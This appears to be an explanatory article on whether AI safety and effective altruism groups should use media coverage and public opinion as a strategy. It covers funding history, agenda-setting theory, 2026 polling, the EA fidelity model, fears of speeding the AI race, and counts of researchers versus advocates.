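# Public Opinion and Media Coverage as a Strategy in AI Risk Advocacy and Effective Altruism

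## What does it mean to use public opinion and media coverage as a strategy?

Using public opinion and media coverage as a strategy means trying to make advanced AI safer by changing what the public believes about AI or how much they care about it. Campaigners seek press and broadcast coverage, and count on voters and customers to put pressure on governments and companies. This strategy is fairly new among people who work on catastrophic risks from AI. For years they put most of their money and staff into research and quiet contact with officials. Since 2023 a growing number have appealed to the public, which some of their colleagues think is a mistake.

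### The worry about advanced AI, and who paid for the early work

AI companies are trying to build systems that can do most or all of the thinking that people do. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early review by what is now the field's largest funder, called it plausible that someone would succeed this century. Such a system might become so much more capable than people that nobody could stop it. If its behaviour were then incompatible with human well-being, it could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. The argument in Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* doesn't assume that the system is conscious or malicious.

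People could also misuse AI, for example to make a dangerous virus. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites a survey in which subject experts and experienced forecasters estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if an AI system matched top virologists on certain laboratory troubleshooting tests. Within months of the survey, leading models had reached some of those abilities.

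Much of the early money for work on these dangers came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund ways to do the most good. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* presents EA primarily as the question of how people with limited resources can help others most. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What’s Effective Altruism?* (2023) traces the name to a group that included the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and gives malaria and malnutrition as typical concerns. The movement's interest extends to AI because of a rule of thumb that, other things being equal, an extra person or dollar does more good where few others are working. Members therefore often work on problems that seem obscure or exaggerated to outsiders. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, uses research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the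 goals people intend) as an example.

Funders followed the same reasoning. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, formed a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy grew out of this partnership and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. In 2015 it gave $1,186,000 towards a call for research proposals from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology (Open Philanthropy, 2017). A year later Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would be a major priority.

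The sums have since grown several hundredfold. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety donations at $409 million in 2025 and expects about $1 billion for 2026. The 2025 figure is about 70% of the total in Manifund's table for that year, though many entries are best guesses and some money appears twice. When one funder supplies that much, its judgement about publicity largely determines how much publicity there is.

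### Research, policy work and advocacy

Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems do what people intend and on detecting when they do not. Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee, designs precautions meant to work even if a model is trying to get around them. Policy work produces proposals for officials and helps carry them out. Think tanks such as RAND and the Center for a New American Security have used Coefficient Giving's support to study how to build enforcement mechanisms into AI chips.

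Advocacy is work meant to persuade the public, journalists or decision-makers. It overlaps with policy work, since a private briefing for a senator can be both. The disputes are mostly about public advocacy, such as protests, open letters, advertising, interviews and films. When Coefficient Giving listed examples of what ten years of its grants had achieved, it chose research, testing tools, public data, policy analysis and training. None was a campaign for a mass audience, although Coefficient Giving wrote in the same article that AI progress had raised the political appetite for advocacy and communications.

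Activists also sort their efforts by where the pressure comes from. In the inside game, they seek change from within institutions through jobs, expert advice and private meetings. In the outside game, they put pressure on institutions through publicity, protest and voters. These categories only partly overlap with the kinds of work. For example, a safety researcher at an AI company does technical research and also plays the inside game.

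Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the inside game with transparency rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, a British government institute that tests leading models, and requirements in the EU's AI Act for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. The Trump administration then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Advocates of public campaigning can reasonably say that a rule few voters have heard of is easy to repeal, but that doesn't show that popular support would have saved these rules.

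Movements can also lobby lawmakers and campaign for public support at the same time, as British abolitionists did. Transformer takes this example from Joseph Miller, who leads the protest group PauseAI UK. The abolitionists founded their committee in 1787, but Parliament didn't ban the slave trade until 1807, and slavery itself lasted about three decades more. That pace will seem slow to anyone who expects AI to match human abilities within a few years.

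### What a campaign can change in a voter's mind

A voter may tell pollsters that she favours strict regulation of AI, but think only about her rent and health insurance when she votes. Whether a campaign can make use of her support depends on which of several effects it is trying to achieve.

Persuasion changes what someone believes. Someone who already supports AI regulation but gives it little priority doesn't need to be persuaded to support it, though a campaign might still convince her of something else, such as that AI could cause human extinction. Her support makes no difference to the campaigners because the issue has little salience for her. Salience is how important a person thinks an issue is compared with other issues, regardless of which side she takes.

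Agenda-setting is the effect of media coverage on which issues people think about. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, explain it through memory: people form judgements from whatever comes to mind most easily, and repeated coverage makes an issue come to mind more easily, regardless of what the reports contain. If AI led the news for a month, our voter might start to rank it as more important without having learned anything or changed her mind about anything. Her vote would change only if this were followed by priming, a change in the standards by which people judge politicians. She would then begin to judge each candidate by what he or she had done about AI.

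The strength of agenda-setting is debatable. Scheufele and Tewksbury define it as a correlation between media emphasis and audience priorities. Moy, Tewksbury and Rinke (2016), in *Agenda-Setting, Priming, and Framing*, define it causally, with more coverage leading people to see an issue as more important. Some of the correlation must come from editors covering what their readers already care about. *Agenda Setting Theory*, a teaching text, adds that the size of the effect depends on context and that audiences on social platforms increasingly shape the media's agenda.

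Framing is the way an issue is presented, which changes the aspects of it that people give weight to. According to Scheufele and Tewksbury, agenda-setting affects whether people think about an issue, while framing affects how they understand it. In their example, a news report links tax policy to unemployment, so readers judge a tax by its effect on jobs. A report can link AI to jobs in the same way, and our voter would then judge an AI law by whether it protects her work. For this to work, the connection must already make sense to her, or the report must give her the background to understand it. She also has to pay attention to the report, whereas exposure alone may be enough for agenda-setting.

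Scheufele and Tewksbury warn against using "framing" too broadly. A message about financial risks and a message about social consequences differ in content as well as presentation, and if every such difference counts as framing, the term covers most of persuasion. People in AI advocacy generally use it in this broad sense, for any choice of which danger to stress.

Our voter is a simplification, but American polling from 2026 suggests that she has a great deal of company. In a Fox News poll that May, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In October most voters told Reuters/Ipsos that they wanted new rules, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). The figures for salience are far lower, and they vary enormously with the question:

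- Offered a list from which they could choose many issues, 35% of adults counted AI among the most important to their vote and 85% counted the economy, in an October AP-NORC survey that EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports.
- Asked in July to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, so few registered voters said AI that it missed the 4% cut-off for the published table of Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*.
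- Asked after the November midterms what had driven their vote, 1% gave AI, the lowest of all the options, according to the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, whom Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes.

Seeing AI on the list reminds people of it, and voters get no such reminder in the booth, so the two lower figures are probably the better guide to how people will vote. Still, the voters in Buchanan's poll were not indifferent to AI. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers.

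### From coverage to policy

Campaigns that work through the public depend on a series of steps. Media coverage makes people aware of a danger, they come to see it as an important issue, and they put pressure on politicians or companies. That pressure then leads to a law, a regulation or a change in company behavior. Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

Coverage may reach only people who already follow the subject, or its audience may not pay attention. People may also become aware of the issue without it becoming salient to them, as with our voter, who has rent and medical bills to pay every month.

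An issue's salience may not create political pressure if voters have nobody to reward for their position on it. In July, Daniller and colleagues found that 51% of American adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, a far higher share than for any of the other eleven issues they asked about. Politicians also have to notice that voters care. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, 6% put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. Later polls suggest the staffers were about right.

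The last link can break because opponents push back. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with about $100 million, and its affiliated groups supported candidates of both parties in the midterms. The link can also break because nobody has a policy ready. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, heard a lot of fear about jobs from young union members and, Mills reports, conceded that there was not yet a robust set of policy answers.

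Each step between coverage and policy is another point where a campaign can fail. As a rough illustration, if each of the four steps after coverage independently had a 50% chance of working, one in sixteen well-covered campaigns would lead to policy. Nobody knows the real odds, and the steps are surely not independent, because an alarming event could make all of them more likely to work at once.

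Some routes are also shorter, since a minister may act on a newspaper article without pressure from voters. The activists who went on hunger strike over AI in 2025 targeted the companies directly. A ballot measure does not require the issue to be salient already, because it puts the question to voters directly. On November 3, 2026, in the same elections in which AI drove 1% of votes, the side opposing data-centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Those voters were thinking about electricity bills and water as well as AI, and a town that refuses a data centre does not make any AI model safer to use. Public pressure can therefore change policy without producing the policy campaigners wanted.

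### The question of allocation

Effective altruists have limited money and people, so they compare how much the next dollar or person would achieve in advocacy and in research. Evidence that publicity sometimes works is therefore not enough to justify funding it. In 2016, Karnofsky justified the move into AI by its importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much difference extra effort makes). These criteria apply just as well to choosing between methods.

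The choice between research and advocacy depends on what an additional dollar would achieve in each, rather than on average returns. Let R(r) be the reduction in risk from spending an amount r on research, and A(a) the reduction from spending an amount a on advocacy. If returns diminish as spending grows, and both activities deserve some money, the best split of a fixed budget is where R′(r) = A′(a), so that the last dollar reduces risk equally in either activity. Even if research has achieved far more than advocacy so far, the next dollar could still reduce risk more if spent on advocacy, because funders have already paid for the best research projects. If advocacy does harm from the first dollar, so that A′(a) is negative, the best amount to spend on it is zero.

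Coefficient Giving observes that money is less interchangeable in policy work than in other causes, because a group's donors affect who will listen to it. A conservative organisation benefits from having recognisably conservative funders, and a European one from European funders. Partly for this reason, Coefficient Giving believes it can usually point outside donors to projects two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant of Good Ventures, its main funder. People are even less interchangeable than money, since a good organiser who joins a protest group would probably not have worked in a machine-learning laboratory otherwise.

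The two sides also have different kinds of evidence. A funder can check whether testers use a tool it paid for, such as Cybench, a test of AI systems' hacking ability that is now a regular part of pre-release checks. To credit a campaign with a law, the funder would have to trace the campaign's effect through each step leading to the law and rule out other causes.

### Landmarks

- **2014:** The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book-length analysis of the risks.
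- **2015:** The Future of Life Institute issues its call for AI safety research proposals.
- **2016:** Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a major priority.
- **2023:** Open letters on pausing AI and on extinction bring the subject to a mass audience.
- **2025–26:** A popular book and then a documentary film take the argument to general audiences.
- **November 2026:** American voters reject data centres almost everywhere they are asked, and choose their candidates on other grounds.

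## Why did effective altruism and AI safety groups avoid mass media?

Effective altruists avoided mass media mainly because they expected journalists to garble their ideas. AI safety researchers shared that worry and also feared that warnings about powerful AI would encourage people to build it. Those were the reasons people gave, though quiet work was also better for status and funding.

Neither group avoided publicity entirely. According to The Anti-Catastrophe League's *The Misfit Prodigy*, Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford brought superintelligent AI onto bestseller lists and into United Nations headquarters. But an author has far more control over a book than over a newspaper interview, and the field seldom sought out ordinary readers and viewers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* concludes that the field's work traditionally "excluded the public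 by design".

### The fidelity model

Fidelity is how much of an idea's detail and nuance survives when people pass it on. Kerry Vaughan of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's conferences and supports its local groups, made fidelity the basis of a media policy. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) starts with the children's game of telephone, in which a whispered message gets garbled as it passes down the line. The problem for effective altruism is a little different. A short article gets the message to readers but leaves out the context, so they come away with something that only resembles effective altruism.

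Vaughan judged each way of spreading ideas by four components:

- **Breadth:** how many ideas there is room for.
- **Depth:** how much nuance the speaker can add to them.
- **Environment:** whether the audience is in a setting where people change their minds.
- **Feedback:** whether the speaker can adapt the message over time to make it more accurate.

A heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four, while a long private conversation does well on all of them because the speaker can cover many ideas, go into detail and correct misunderstandings as they appear.

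Vaughan's main example was earning to give, or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. William MacAskill had set out the full argument in a 15-page philosophy paper. It depends on whether someone else would have done the job anyway, what the person is unusually good at, and what skills they would gain elsewhere. When he and other early promoters gave the press a simpler version, the headlines included "Join Wall Street. Save the world." People then told effective altruists that the movement was about earning as much as possible and giving it to charities that GiveWell recommends.

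The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had once made mass media a key focus, but it turned to books, podcasts, conferences and local groups, and tried to establish its ideas in universities. CEA's *Models of Community Building*, a 2019 summary, drew the same lesson about mass media and added that CEA should concentrate on people who were already highly engaged.

The model ranks media by accuracy but doesn't account for how much harm each inaccuracy does. Vaughan later acknowledged that some misunderstandings do much less harm than others, and became more relaxed about publicity for effective giving. A campaigner can also choose a message that stays useful after people have simplified it. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, defends the slogan "Pause AI" for this reason in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Listeners who forget the policy may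 still remember that AI is dangerous and that there is something they can support. Another participant objected that people could take the slogan to mean stopping all AI, including narrow systems that would save lives.

### Awareness and inclination

Vaughan drew on the model of movement growth in Cotton-Barratt's *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015), which describes each person by their awareness and inclination. Awareness is how much someone knows about a movement, and inclination is how favourably they regard it, or would regard it if they knew more. People who actively pursue and promote the movement's ideas are high on both. Publicity that raises awareness but damages inclination can bring in members in the short term but leave the movement smaller in the long run.

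Cotton-Barratt illustrated this with a hypothetical movement of 10,000 people that gains 10 a day and will eventually reach one million. A controversial stunt brings in 300 new members at once but permanently puts off 1% of the people who would ever have joined. At the movement's present size, 1% is only 100 people, so the stunt looks like a bargain. To find its long-term value, he used this formula:

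Benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time by which growth moves forward

The stunt's 300 recruits equal 30 days of growth. Moving growth forward by 30 days adds 990,000 × 30 person-days of work, or about 81,000 person-years. But the movement also levels off 10,000 people lower, which loses 200,000 person-years over the twenty years after that, more than twice what the stunt added.

Cotton-Barratt's model favours raising awareness if nearly everyone would join the movement once they knew enough, or if the movement has a natural size that nobody can change. But he thought effective altruism would probably remain controversial and that its eventual size could vary greatly with its reputation, so he recommended making people more favourably inclined towards it and avoiding needless hostility. He described his numerical estimates for effective altruism as "basically pulled out of my head".

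### Recruits and voters

Cotton-Barratt was counting people who would give years of work or a share of their income. A campaign for a law needs much less from each person, so an article can be more effective than a conversation.

Suppose an AI safety group can spend the same staff time on either one newspaper article or 200 long conversations with people who have already shown interest. The article would have 500,000 readers, 1,000 of whom would be suited to full-time work on AI risk. These figures are invented.

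| | Newspaper article | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 500,000 | 200 |
| Potential recruits among them | 1,000 | 200 |
| Recruits gained | 20 | 20 |
| Potential recruits put off for good | 50 | 2 |
| **Net recruits** | **−30** | **+18** |
| People who come to support an AI law | 10,000 | 150 |
| People who turn against it | 5,000 | 10 |
| **Net supporters of the law** | **+5,000** | **+140** |

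The conversations are far better for recruitment, but the article gains more voter support, even after subtracting the 5,000 people it turns against the law. The conversations could gain at most 200 supporters, and the article would exceed that with a net gain of just one reader in 2,000.

The recruitment result depends on the 50 people whom the article puts off. If it put off nobody, it would gain 20 recruits, slightly more than the conversations. Effective altruists had no good measure of how many people media coverage put off. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours, came closest. He wrote in 2022 that, in most surveys he had seen, only about 5% of members had come in through the media, although most people who had heard of EA had heard of it that way. He inferred that media coverage produced few members and perhaps most of the movement's enemies. But people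 are poor judges of what influenced them, and someone who credits a friend may have listened to that friend because of an article.

Effective altruism had also come to need fewer ordinary supporters. *Responses and Testimonies on EA Growth*, a collection of replies to a blogger who had asked why the movement seemed to have stalled, attributes this partly to a shift from earning to give towards recruiting talented people. Far fewer people can do AI safety research than can donate part of a salary. *Making Effective Altruism Enormous* instead takes success to mean that the world at large adopts the movement's ideas and goals, so a policy that produces a few thousand excellent recruits would fall far short.

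Cotton-Barratt advised even more care in politics. He thought inclination could matter especially where success depends on policy, because a small group without opponents may move policy more easily than a large group with loud ones. For AI, though, silence can no longer prevent opposition, because the industry already has a political network, Leading the Future. Most American voters also already favour AI regulation, which is closer to the case in which Cotton-Barratt's model supports raising awareness, although the model leaves out salience.

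### The dispute over CEA's media policy

*Revisiting EA's media policy* (Arepo, 2022) criticized CEA for following Vaughan's fidelity model for five years on little more than anecdotes. It was published in December 2022, weeks after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the prominent EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried. Arepo was unsure whether it is better to have a few people doing almost exactly what effective altruists want or many people doing something roughly like it. The philosopher Peter Singer's argument for animal welfare turned into an animal rights movement with a different philosophy, and his case for veganism turned into campaigns to eat less meat. Both would count as distortions under Vaughan's model, but Arepo thought both had done animals a lot of good.

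Arepo also argued that when a movement's supporters refuse interviews, journalists are left to rely on its critics. When a reporter from *The Economist* tried to visit a Blackpool hotel that housed effective altruists, the people running it turned him away at the door. He published an article anyway, reporting that no resident was keen to talk and quoting a neighbouring hotelier's complaint about noise.

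Arepo thought welcoming the reporter would have led to a better article. Todd thought the mistake was considering the visit at all. Holly Morgan, who handled the request, replied that she had refused mainly because of her own experience with journalists, exhaustion, and the fear that publicity would attract freeloaders. The episode is weak evidence for either side, since we can't know what the reporter would have written after a friendly visit.

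Other commenters on Arepo's post were just as divided. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the discussion site LessWrong, said that almost everyone he knew who had given interviews on community matters in the past ten years had regretted it because journalists twisted their words, though he accepted that he might have heard more about the bad cases. Sebastian Schwiecker, who founded the German donation organisation Effektiv Spenden, had spoken to 20 or 30 journalists in three years without turning any down, and called every experience positive. He mostly discussed giving to present-day causes, which he thought might be easier to explain. One commenter suggested, half-jokingly, deciding each interview request by coin toss to find out whether refusing makes the coverage better or worse.

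It is also uncertain how much CEA's policy constrained anyone. Arepo had heard of an organisation that lost CEA-directed funding partly because it seemed too accommodating to the media. Todd replied that the large EA organisations made their own decisions about outreach and received far more funding from Open Philanthropy than from CEA. As he understood it, CEA minimised media contact only from about 2017 to 2019 and became much more open to it from 2020.

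Social media raised a similar problem. A campaigner who had trained more than 500 activists accepted that Twitter is a poor place for nuance, but argued that CEA was wrong to conclude that it should stay away. The campaigner's reasoning was that users will discuss effective altruism anyway, and if its organisations do not take part, users will see only second-hand versions, which may be worse than the short version an official account could give them. This argument is a good reason to correct errors that are already spreading, but a weaker reason to publicise an idea that few people have heard of.

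CEA has since changed direction. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Stewardship*, its strategy for 2025–26, includes growing the community and improving the EA brand.

### The fear of speeding up the race

AI safety researchers had a more serious reason for caution. Warning people about advanced AI involves persuading them that it would be immensely powerful. Some listeners may remember only that it is powerful. Others may believe it is dangerous and decide that they should build it before someone less careful does. Either way, more money goes into AI and researchers have less time to make it safe.

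The founding of OpenAI is the standard example. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. The following year, Sam Altman wrote in an essay that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence (quoted in Nielsen 2025, *ASI existential risk*). A few months later he co-founded OpenAI.

Altman plainly understood that AI could be dangerous, so the problem was more than a garbled message. OpenAI first tried to reduce the danger by sharing its work openly, and the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* explains why people who feared AI could disagree about this approach. If AI improves slowly, many systems will be similarly strong and the main worry is who controls them, so openness makes sense. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, feared a sudden jump to superhuman ability. In that case, openness could help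 a careless developer build something that nobody can control.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, later included the example in a general theory of "pessimization," his term for achieving the opposite of one's goal. Pessimization can be indirect, when people who care about a problem create ideas and tools that help others make it worse. Ngo thinks this happens most easily when advocates have no good proposals for what their audience should do. In his account, early AI safety advocates made people aware of the risk but had few practical strategies to offer, and much of that awareness led people to found AI companies.

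*Pessimization is just ordinary failure*, a reply to Ngo on LessWrong, accepts that many people heard that AI was huge but missed the warning that it was a threat. It objects that Ngo compares activists with an imaginary group that makes no mistakes, rather than with whoever would have taken their place. It argues that without the early AI safety community, the people thinking about advanced AI would have been optimistic futurists who barely noticed the risks. Ngo conceded that people could use his concept to demoralise activists, and that it shouldn't determine anyone's actions by itself.

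The OpenAI story is also weaker evidence against mass media than it appears. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind in January 2014, six months before Bostrom's book, so a race was likely anyway. The warnings may have affected who joined the race and when. OpenAI's founders were also wealthy, well-connected technologists, the kind of people the inside game is meant to reach. Newspaper readers who become alarmed about AI are very unlikely to start an AI company.

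Technical safety research can speed up AI development too. Nielsen argues that much alignment research hastens the arrival of catastrophic capabilities, and Ngo suspects that tests for dangerous abilities will help companies develop those abilities. A funder who rejects publicity because it could speed up the AI race should therefore hold technical research to the same standard.

The argument is stronger for governments. A government that learns how much military and economic power AI could bring, but not that it might lose control of the system, has a reason to race. Some effective altruists therefore think a partly informed government could be more dangerous than one that is ignorant or fully informed.

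### Whether to slow AI at all

Until late 2022, many AI safety researchers also saw little point in public support because they didn't think anyone could slow AI down. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) described colleagues who had spent 15 years trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI as unrealistic because it meant coordinating too many people.

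Some expected public pressure to backfire. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Grace quotes, predicted that a campaign for regulation would fail and that AI researchers would come to see safety advocates as enemies and Luddites. Yudkowsky wrote that he had avoided publicly connecting AI labs with human extinction and had told others to do the same. He expected the public to be powerless against the heads of the labs.

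Grace replied that asking for caution does not betray AI researchers, since the median researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–10%. She added that people outside the AI safety community could make the case without damaging its relationships. She only tentatively favoured slowing AI, and mainly wanted her colleagues to stop dismissing the idea without much thought.

She also questioned whether the situation was really an arms race. In her simple model, two sides each choose whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that costs both sides 10. A side that builds alone therefore has an even chance of gaining 9 or losing 11, for an average of −1. Its average results in every case are:

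| | Other side holds back | Other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0 | −10 |
| **You build** | −1 | −6 |

Each side does best by copying the other, so two sides that trust each other can both hold back. This result depends on p, the chance of catastrophe. Building alone yields 9(1 − p) − 11p, or 9 − 20p, which is positive only if p is below 45%. Below that level, each side should build regardless of what the other does, and above 90%, neither should ever build.

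Suppose, extending Grace's example, that a publicity campaign convinces both sides that the prize is worth 30 units instead of 10. Building alone is then worthwhile until p reaches 72.5%. Publicity might therefore favour a race if it mainly raises people's estimate of the prize, and restraint if it mainly raises their estimate of the danger. Real governments and companies are far more complicated, as Grace said of her own models.

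LessWrong users also debated how the general public would respond to warnings about AI risk. One described a rough consensus among effective altruists that speaking bluntly about the risk would cause social havoc. Another found this patronising, and argued that public understanding of climate change had led to a lot of action. A third replied that climate change had become a partisan issue, and that half of American politicians now felt obliged to oppose action on it. The policy researcher Anton Leicht has since made a fuller case against building a popular movement.

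The Existential Risk Observatory, which was set up to inform the public about these dangers, answered on more practical grounds that a first article or book was unlikely to do irreversible damage, because it wouldn't convince enough people. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Bostrom and others had already sought publicity for AI risk, with little visible effect. A typical news outlet still ran perhaps a few articles a year on the subject, compared with dozens or hundreds on climate change. Newcomers therefore had room to experiment, and many of them could never have worked on alignment anyway.

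This argument is a good answer to the fear of causing panic or ruining a subject for good. It is less convincing about the race, where one reader with a billion dollars could matter more than all the others. If it is right, the benefits of publicity are also limited, and the Observatory accepted that real progress would take a lot of time, effort and money.

### Sounding like science fiction

Researchers also worried that talk of machines taking over would make them look ridiculous. When Morgan advised the Blackpool hotel about *The Economist*, one of her fears was that the article would make effective altruism seem to be all about killer robots.

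Cotton-Barratt gave a reason to build credibility before seeking attention. Anti-poverty charities could point to methods that worked, but in 2015 people concerned with existential risk had little credible work to show, so he thought research that clearly helped with the problem was one of the best ways to attract support. This was sensible advice for a field that had just published its first research agendas, but it applies less as the body of research grows.

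The takeover story may put people off. Nielsen believes that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and so wrongly dismiss existential risk altogether. He would rather stress the power such a system gives its users and how much easier it could make creating dangerous technologies.

Grace, by contrast, couldn't remember having trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, and suspected that the most stubborn sceptics were intellectuals close to the field. One of her readers replied that friends and family thought they were crazy whenever they raised it. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that people most worried about present economic problems may still "believe in Skynet", the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. If so, the subject may sound less strange to voters than researchers fear.

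### Warning too early

In 2023, open letters and interviews brought the risk of extinction from AI to a mass audience. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, worried that this success had come too soon. He thought AI capable of causing extinction was most likely more than ten years away, and that by 2028 people might have seen many benefits from AI and some familiar harms, but nothing close to a catastrophe. The politicians and scientists who had spoken up would then look foolish, and the public would be harder to persuade as the real danger approached.

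He didn't think the outreach had been wrong, and accepted that such early support might prove necessary. But he wanted advocates to say openly that nobody knew when the danger would arrive, and to explain why some decisions couldn't wait. He also advised them to cooperate with researchers studying AI's present harms, who might well seem, five years later, to have been right.

One reader replied that the warnings would seem more reasonable over time because AI would keep doing impressive new things. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader thought useful and apparently harmless products would make people less willing to believe in the risk, until it was too late.

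The evidence so far favors the more optimistic reader. The Fox News poll of May 2026 found that most American voters consider AI regulation urgent. But the year Ó hÉigeartaigh chose as a test is still more than a year away, and voters who want regulation because of jobs or electricity bills may have stopped listening to warnings about extinction.

An early warning may be worth giving even if it reduces credibility somewhat. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and that a campaign now would do good if it does and harm if it arrives later. The campaign is worthwhile if the good would be more than four times the harm, because the harm is four times as likely. Being open about the uncertainty reduces the harm, although Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that uncertainty is hard to convey in the media.

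## How much effort goes into advocacy, and what keeps it low?

Some of the field's oldest organisations have dropped their caution about publicity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which spent two decades on the theory of AI alignment, has turned its whole strategy towards communications. But advocates were still a small minority of the field in 2025, the latest year with published staff counts.

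### Counting researchers and advocates

The best-known count of researchers and advocates covers AI governance in the United States, meaning work on the laws, standards and institutions that could constrain AI developers. In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a Washington advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He counted people with titles such as "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers and people in government relations, communications or engagement as advocates, and he divided managers and support staff between the two. He found 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

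Green-Lowe often rounded this to three. Segerie (2026) gives 3.6 in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, but he cites the same count, so the two figures are a single piece of evidence.

The count depends heavily on whom Green-Lowe left out. He excluded technical safety researchers and the large British research groups, who would have raised the ratio. He also excluded the ten staff of his own organisation, which was running out of money. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. Some researchers also brief officials. Green-Lowe estimated that if they all spent a tenth of their time doing so, half as effectively as professionals, the balance would be about 180 to 65. He had a stake in the result, since most of the field's institutional donors had turned his group down. He also kept his list of names semi-private.

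The advocates he counts are also mainly people who try to influence government. The count would leave out someone who makes videos about AI for a living, so it is better evidence of a shortage of lobbyists than of a shortage of public campaigners.

Stephen McAleese counted the whole field worldwide in the same year and found about 1,100 full-time staff, 620 of them in technical safety. The nine organisations he labelled as advocacy groups had 79 staff, or 7% of the total. The largest, the protest group PauseAI, had 20. McAleese found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. Readers reported both undercounts and overcounts. One research centre had 18 technical staff, not the ten he had listed. An employee of another, listed with 25 staff, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Neither McAleese's count nor Green-Lowe's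 includes volunteers.

Green-Lowe thinks there should be more advocates than researchers, because policy research mostly does good by making advocates more effective. A building crew of a thousand can use a full-time surveyor, but a crew of two needs both people to build. A simple formula, which is not his, shows how much research would have to help to justify the present balance. Let A be the number of advocates and R the number of researchers, and suppose that

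Results = A × R^β

where β measures how strongly research improves each advocate's work. For a fixed total staff, the best number of researchers per advocate is then β. A ratio of 3.6 would be right only if doubling the number of researchers made every advocate twelve times as effective, which is hard to believe. Segerie would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for each researcher. Equal numbers would be right if doubling research doubled each advocate's effectiveness, and three to one if it added about 26%.

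The formula leaves out research that helps without any advocate, such as a study that a regulator reads or one that stops a group from promoting a harmful law. It also treats people as interchangeable. Green-Lowe himself says that the best advocates tend to enjoy meeting strangers, and that few people who choose research do.

### What the field's leaders want

Many leaders of the field also favour a shift. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs an invitation-only meeting for them, the Summit on Existential Security, and 59 attendees agreed to let the organisers publish their answers to a survey in February 2026. Attendees could choose up to three of 14 sub-fields as those most in need of significantly more resources. Advocacy was in the top group, along with policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research,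 which came tenth. The question was about extra resources, and technical safety already had more than half of the field's staff, so the low ranking doesn't mean that attendees thought it unimportant.

One critic objected that the organisers had invited people who shared a set of views, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then presented their agreement as the opinion of the field's leaders. He guessed that this circle represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser agreed that the guests were chosen for their concern about existential risk, but said many had probably answered before reading the memos.

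A second critic listed groups he thought such a meeting could miss, including MIRI, PauseAI and academic machine learning. More guests from MIRI and PauseAI would probably have raised the score for advocacy, while more academics might have lowered it. The disputed memos were about people using AI to seize power, so they probably had little effect on that score. The survey is a poor guide to the whole field, but there is no clear reason to think it exaggerates support for advocacy. It is less clear whether the attendees had private lobbying or mass campaigns in mind.

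### Why research attracts more people and money

Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does the kind of work he wants funders to support, and he tells readers to discount his views accordingly. He attributes the low effort on advocacy partly to status. Researchers can point to papers and citations, while much of the work that changes policy happens in private meetings that colleagues never hear about. "There is no h-index for minds changed", he writes, referring to a common measure of how often a researcher is cited. The people who evaluate think tanks often like new arguments, as researchers do, and it seems to him that a new research organisation finds funding more easily than a new advocacy group.

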